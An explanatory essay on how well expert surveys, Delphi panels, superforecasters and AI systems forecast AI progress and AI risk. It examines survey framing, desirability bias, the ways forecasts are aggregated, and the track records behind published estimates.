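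The research group AI Impacts tries to avoid hand-picking experts by writing to everyone it can find who has recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted, answered the group's 2023 survey. News coverage focused on one result, a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

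Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the critics' objections. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected people with less email to answer, or a stronger wish to be heard, were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

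In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that the team offered $50 to raise the response rate. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. She also found that women were about a third less likely than average to take part, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People with a first degree from Asia were 16% less likely to take part. Those who did take part expected advanced AI sooner and thought it riskier, so the group's lower response rate would have made the results less alarming.

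Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People with a strong interest in AI risk may well have been keener to reply, but they did not produce the headline figure.

This finding doesn't answer Mitchell's complaint about the venues, because AI Impacts never invited people who publish only at ethics conferences. But it lends some support to Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part and doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. If the median answer was the same among people who had barely considered the subject as among everyone else, careful analysis may have had little effect on it.

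Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The survey is strong enough to do that, since it takes much weaker evidence than estimating the risk would.

### Experts who rate themselves

Organisers of large Delphis often ask people to rate their own knowledge of each topic. In experiments by Dalkey and Brockhoff, these ratings did not identify the most accurate people. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, examined a German technology Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. He considered self-rating an acceptable way to choose experts, but found that people who rated their knowledge higher were more optimistic.

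Tichy attributes top specialists' optimism to their involvement in the work and says they underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to use it. Their optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones. This fits his explanation if the remaining obstacles to these innovations are mostly practical ones that specialists rarely deal with. Top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government, perhaps because they had more to gain.

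He recommends mixing specialists with less specialised people from different kinds of employer. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, examined Japan's fifth national survey, which had included both specialists and people with less expertise. They concluded instead that using only experts would make the survey more reliable.

Both studies appeared before most of the forecast dates had arrived, so neither could establish which respondents were more accurate. Specialists might give steadier answers than other people and still be too hopeful. Organisers can avoid choosing between the groups by publishing the specialists' dates separately, as NISTEP did for Japan's sixth survey. If the specialists' dates are consistently earlier, the cause may be the bias Tichy described or it may be better knowledge. The fifth survey's forecasts ran to 2020, so researchers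 with the original questionnaires could now check which explanation was right.

### Wishes that affect probabilities

Experts with no financial stake in a technology may still want it to succeed. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) analysed six Delphi studies in *Desirability bias in foresight* and found that participants rated desirable developments as more probable than neutral ones, and undesirable developments as less probable. The bias shrank over the rounds but did not always disappear.

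Suppose everyone on a panel would give a new technology a 40% chance if they had no feelings about it, and that wanting it adds 10 percentage points while dreading it subtracts 10. The average is still 40% if half the panel wants it and half dreads it, but it rises to 50% if everyone wants it, and then nobody would argue for a lower figure in the next round. Ecken and colleagues also see strong wishes shared by the whole panel as the main danger to decisions.

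An organiser can look for desirability bias by asking panellists how much they want each development and comparing their answers with their probabilities. Ecken and colleagues propose a procedure for estimating the size of the bias after the study has finished. Adjusting for the whole relationship between desirability and probability could overcorrect, though, because a panellist with good reason to think a technology will be cheap and safe also has good reason to think it more desirable and more likely. Recruiting people with opposing hopes avoids the need for that correction.

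Hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, so this bias should lower estimates of catastrophic risk. Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect a bias that raises them, and both biases could be present at once.

### Asking for a date or a probability

*Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* groups desirability bias with framing (the effect of a question's wording) and anchoring (the influence of a number or example people have just seen). All three affect panellists' first estimates, before they receive any feedback.

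AI Impacts measures the effect of question framing by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. It asked half of them how many years it would take for an event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible, and the other half for the event's probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the median answers for when machines could outperform people at every task and in every occupation.

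| Machines better and cheaper at | Years until a 50% chance | Probability within fixed periods |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% in 20 years, 50% in 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% in 20 years, 10% in 50 years |

For tasks, people asked to name a date gave an even chance in 20 years, while those asked for the chance within a set period gave only 30% for the same 20 years. After fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, Grace and colleagues put the even-chance date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, differences between the people in the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. People asked when the chance will reach 90% may infer from the question that it eventually will, whereas people asked about the next 20 years can easily answer zero.

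Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation is arguably a collection of tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. Before asking about all occupations, AI Impacts asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had people name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led people to give later dates. Only the tasks version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

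Grace and colleagues don't know whether asking for dates or for probabilities is more accurate, so they give the two versions equal weight, but the average of two inconsistent answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Adamczewski also combines the answers about tasks with those about occupations, partly because he found that the tasks result had received far more publicity. People who have read only that AI researchers expect human-level machines by 2047 don't know that a differently worded question moved the date by 69 years.

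### Asking about extinction

Dietterich also objected that some AI Impacts questions required respondents to assume that machines better than humans at every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey covered extinction without specifying how it would happen.

AI Impacts asked about extremely bad outcomes in four different ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%, which is reassuringly stable compared with the timelines. However, all four versions mentioned human extinction, so comparing them can't show whether mentioning it makes people take it more seriously. Three of them combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to everyone dying.

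The answer format can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post by Yarrow Bouchard, cites an earlier study in which the same institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

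Those respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers, and the study changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Grace argues that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. Her argument makes an error of that size unlikely among AI researchers, but an organiser asking about very small risks should still test both formats.

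### When a share of votes becomes a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and the public. One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would best match that scenario.

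Bouchard objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

A blogger took up the argument (titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*) and showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Here is a version of that calculation. An expert believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

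0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

LEAP's scoring rule penalises squared errors, so 35% is also her best answer. If she had the same view of the panel but answered 23%, that would mean she gave rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

The institute asked the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this and stressed that the problem affected one question out of 18.

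By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction can't show what the respondents meant. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted that he had misread the question. AI Impacts has people think aloud while they answer draft questions, a test that might have exposed the confusion before this survey went out.

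titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, then adding a separate question about the panel's vote that researchers can score. LEAP has since moved closer to the direct question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a later wave asked panellists for timelines for a rapid-progress scenario.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee, and that none of the three scenarios described stagnation. This could have anchored panellists to fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Giving a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios would show whether the choice affected the answers.

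### One number from many answers

Suppose that nine experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and one gives it 91%. The mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Another method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 2%. The analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root:

(1/99)^(9/10) × (91/9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.02.

Odds of 0.02 to 1 are a probability of about 2%. Other sets of answers show how differently the three methods behave.

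| Ten answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 1%, one says 91% | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| Six say 1%, four say 91% | 37% | 1% | 14% |
| Nine say 10%, one says 0% | 9% | 10% | 0% |

The mean makes sense when any of the experts could be right and the analyst can't tell which. If a government could prevent a catastrophe for 5% of the damage it would cause, a 10% risk would justify the expense, but a risk of 1% or 2% would not. But one careless or exaggerated answer can determine the decision. The mean also barely changes when a very small probability becomes even smaller. In Adamczewski's example, the mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 3.2% to 1.0%.

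The median is safer when an outlying answer is probably a mistake or a protest. But in the table's second row, the median is still 1% even though four of the ten experts are almost certain of a catastrophe. Yokoo blamed this property of medians for the Japanese forecast that predicted cloned livestock would arrive nearly 20 years later than they did.

The geometric mean of odds is defensible when experts can really tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. If new evidence should double every expert's odds, the analyst can double the odds before or after combining them and get the same result. But a single answer of 0% reduces the result to zero, whatever the other experts answer. Adamczewski could not use this method on the AI Impacts data because too many of the fitted curves were practically at 0 or 1.

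A few extreme answers can distort the mean of a panel's dates. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, which makes no difference to a median. But the mean time until an even chance of automating every occupation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Fewer than one "never" per hundred respondents would be enough to produce that mean.

An analyst should choose the averaging method before seeing the answers, since the choice can change a result tenfold. Even a well-chosen average may describe hardly anyone on the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. In the AI Impacts data, many people thought it almost impossible that every occupation would be automated by 2080, and many others thought it almost certain. Adamczewski's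 combined median for automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of the experts gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. He therefore recommends publishing the range of opinion with the average.

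## Who has forecast AI progress best

LEAP's panellists disagree widely, but some developments that they and earlier panels forecast have now happened, so researchers can check who came closest. Researchers can compare forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters, simple rules that extend a trend and, more recently, AI systems.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did.

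Four of these questions concerned AI systems' results in tests and competitions. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
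| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved after 2022, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but only if the outcomes were independent.

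On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

In both AI and climate, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. They may therefore have done better on AI as much because they were optimistic about their own field as because they knew more about it. Tichy found the same kind of optimism in the German and Austrian Delphis. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, that optimism would have made the experts less accurate than the superforecasters on AI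 too.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, which would put a participant in roughly the bottom 3%.

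Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend, neither of which requires expertise. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but not than extending the trend.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. AI test scores are neither, so this result doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the experts on AI.

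The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose estimates of extinction risk to believe. But the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With so few people and questions, the study could have missed a weak relationship. So far, neither the people most worried about extinction nor those least worried have shown a better record on these questions.

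### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI checked the results.

The 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents were much more bullish about AI than most experts.

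The survey covered five benchmarks, or standard tests. The starting scores here include the results of o3, a model OpenAI had just announced.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
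| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. So predicting no change, which had been hard to beat on the tournament's mixture of questions, worked poorly for AI benchmarks.

The largest miss was on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests, based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, that some ignored the existing trend and others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Knowing more about the technology might not have prevented the second mistake, which was about companies' behaviour.

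Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the error. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct figure. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

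Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, about the score for answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone's accuracy.

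Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, though not significantly. A belief that powerful AI was close therefore doesn't seem to explain the good benchmark forecasts. People who agree about next year's test scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for the economy.

### LEAP's early results

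LEAP began in June 2025, so most of its forecasts are still open. Some have already proved too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

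The experts' forecast appears to have been off by five years, but the score came from solving five of 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved only one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts may have underestimated both how fast AI was improving and how easily a score can jump on such a short test.

In April and May 2026, panellists forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and superforecasters' was 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the gain the panel expected, with more than seven months of the year left.

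Superforecasters may no longer be the more cautious group. In the same survey, their median date for AI completing eight-hour tasks was 2028, while the experts' was 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panellists again to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale for comparing technologies. Over nine months, the average rose by 0.20 points among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower. Because superforecasters have revised their views faster than the experts, their low forecasts in 2022 may be a poor guide to how well they would forecast now.

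### The Millennium Prize question

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each in 2000, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in solving one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took part in that survey between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Murphy and colleagues give their answers:

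| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% |

Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. People with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They also pointed to AI's gold-medal results at the Olympiad. People with low forecasts replied that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon using known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a mathematician's whole career. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all.

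In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof came about 14 months after the LEAP survey closed.

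Few people expected it, even shortly beforehand. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis itself, though Claude had advanced a related problem. Metaculus users had also expected a longer wait. On a question opened by isinlor (2020), a forecast by 61 users, apparently from late 2025, put the next Millennium solution at September 2031, with only a 25% chance before October 2028.

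### What one early proof can show

LEAP may not count the proof until long after the event. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports a solution and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The panel might doubt that it was indispensable, because AI Forecast Ledger also reports that someone announced a human-only proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on the same day.

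Clay also waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP report, took this to mean that the 2027 question was almost certain to resolve as "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. LEAP's wording doesn't require Clay to have awarded the prize, so an earlier public statement might be enough.

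If Clay makes no such statement by the end of 2027, the median expert's 10% will receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI helped prove the hypothesis 13 months before the deadline. More than seven years passed between the publication of the Poincaré proof and the award, and a similar delay could make the 2030 question resolve as "no" as well. Forecasters could then receive good official scores for believing that AI was not capable of helping with the proof.

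The date of the proof is therefore also evidence of how well the experts understood AI. It favours, by 5 to 1, an expert who gave a 50% chance by 2030 over one who gave 10%. For the 2040 forecasts, it favours 81% over 30% by only 2.7 to 1.

In these ratios, low forecasts count as doubts about AI, but some of them reflected doubts about how fast Clay would act. This is clearest for 2027, which Mayland gave 2%. He gave 40% for a deadline three years later, so the 2% is very weak evidence of his opinion of AI.

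One early success also can't show that the median forecast was badly calibrated. If the experts' 20% chance by the end of 2030 was spread evenly over the period, it implied about a 5% chance by November 2026. A panel that answers dozens of questions should expect a few outcomes that unlikely. People also notice and remember spectacular failures more than other forecasts. The fairest check would be to score every LEAP question that has resolved.

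Still, forecasters underestimated progress on the 2022 benchmarks, the Olympiad, Cybench and LiveCodeBench Pro as well as the proof. The proof undermines one of the reasons behind the low forecasts, that AI could not contribute to mathematics of this depth without a fundamentally new design. It gives less support to the high forecasters' favourite reason, since Hassabis runs a rival company and press reports had linked his remark to a different problem.

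### AI systems as forecasters

The same improvements have made AI better at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best language model. By July 2026, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

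The leading system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning to produce the final probability.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts. The institute therefore has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

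Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and systems can see the market's price, which can be read as a probability. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had convincingly beaten the price. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the humans had not shown that they could improve on the market price for these questions either.

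In a more recent comparison, Metaculus had ten of its professional forecasters and a group of AI systems, or "bots", answer the same 99 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. It picked the ten bots with the best scores on other questions and combined their forecasts into one. This resembles Cooke's use of seed questions, but Metaculus used about 200 of them instead of ten.

For a yes-or-no question that resolves as "yes", the bot team's score is

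100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so zero means that the teams tied and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. Neither of the 2026 differences is statistically significant.

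The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that only four did so by summer. He also found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so averaging more forecasters doesn't help if most of those added are poor.

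Some sceptics have changed their minds. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In August 2026, he judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close. At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer competition.

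### Where AI forecasters are untested

Nearly all of these results come from questions that resolve within months, so, like most of the human record, they provide little evidence about forecasting distant events or rare disasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) identifies three other kinds of question on which AI forecasters have not yet been shown to perform well.

In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters, and a new test is under way.

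Causal questions are harder still. A forecaster may correctly predict a weak economy if the opposition wins an election, because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already weak. That doesn't mean the opposition's victory would cause the weakness, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what happens. This lets them score causal forecasts exactly, though an AI system that understands a game's economy may not understand a real one.

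According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. So an AI system that matches superforecasters on elections and interest rates may also underestimate AI progress as they do.

None of these studies compares experts, superforecasters, trend rules and AI forecasters on the same AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is well placed to make this comparison because it runs both LEAP and ForecastBench. It could give AI systems each new set of LEAP questions on the day panellists receive it, record what a trend rule would predict, and score all four sets of forecasts as the questions resolve.

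## How panels produce estimates of AI risk

Forecasters can check their predictions of benchmark scores within a year or two, but they can't yet check predictions of AI catastrophe because none has happened. For now, the best way to judge these estimates is to look at how panels produce them. Researchers have asked a large Delphi panel to estimate the risk directly, asked smaller panels to estimate the parts of a risk separately, and tried using language models in place of people.

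### A Delphi on 24 kinds of risk

In June 2026, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. The study ran three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed. It covered 24 domains, from loss of privacy to weapons.

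Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. They did not have to answer seed questions or show a forecasting record. They rated only the domains they said they knew about, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each domain, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts. Between rounds, they saw one another's reasons and charts of the group's answers. For the next round, the organisers filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

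These are the five domains with the highest average severity:

| Domain | Mean chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval for the mean | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
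| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 domains had a mean of 10% or more. With mitigations, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The intervals show how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how widely the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on how much probability to give the catastrophic level, so a few very high answers could account for much of a mean. The team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

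Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing domains, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a domain across it. They also accept that people who volunteer for such surveys and rate only their own specialities may be more worried than other experts.

One of the 24 domains was harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale had no entry for this, so the organisers told experts to adapt the entry for human rights. Several experts commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the domain out of their charts for that reason, but the headline finding about "all 24" domains still includes it.

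### What counts as a catastrophe

Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. These thresholds are far from equivalent. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths about a hundred times worse than the financial threshold.

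The team raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. The question seems to allow losses to add up over the five years, in which case $20 billion a year would be enough to reach the new threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so AI would have to account for only a modest share of it. An expert who thought AI would never kill a million people could therefore still give "weapons and cyberattacks" a high probability. Because each expert gave a single figure for all types of harm, nobody can tell how much of the 21% refers to deaths.

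Press reports mostly described the threshold for catastrophe in terms of deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with one-in-five odds that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions", and gave the financial threshold only further down. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) made a different mistake, stating in its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The figure of about 20% was the mean of the experts' probabilities, not the share of experts who held that view. The mean would be 20% if every expert answered 20%, or if a fifth answered 100% and the rest answered zero.

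The universities' own publicity encouraged some of this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines catastrophe properly, but its first takeaway is that 18 domains "carry" a probability of at least 10%, which makes an estimate sound like a measurement. MIT Sloan describes the risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds. The paper itself is more careful and states that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

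Participants in the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite gave much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people. The Delphi's 21.5% is about 60 to 2,000 times as high, for a death toll 800 times smaller. The two sets of numbers would agree if each tenfold rise in the death toll made a catastrophe roughly 4 to 14 times less likely. Nobody knows the real ratio for AI, and the Delphi's figure includes catastrophes that kill nobody, so this comparison can't show that either group is wrong.

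### Whether the 24 estimates fit together

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high. But under business as usual it must be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities, because any catastrophe in that domain would count.

If the 18 domains were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

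1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If each of 24 independent domains had a 5% risk even with mitigations, the chance of the outcome occurring in at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. An 85% chance of a million deaths by 2030 would be an extraordinary claim, but it would be fairly ordinary to claim an 85% chance that AI contributes to $100 billion of losses from hacking, fraud and unemployment.

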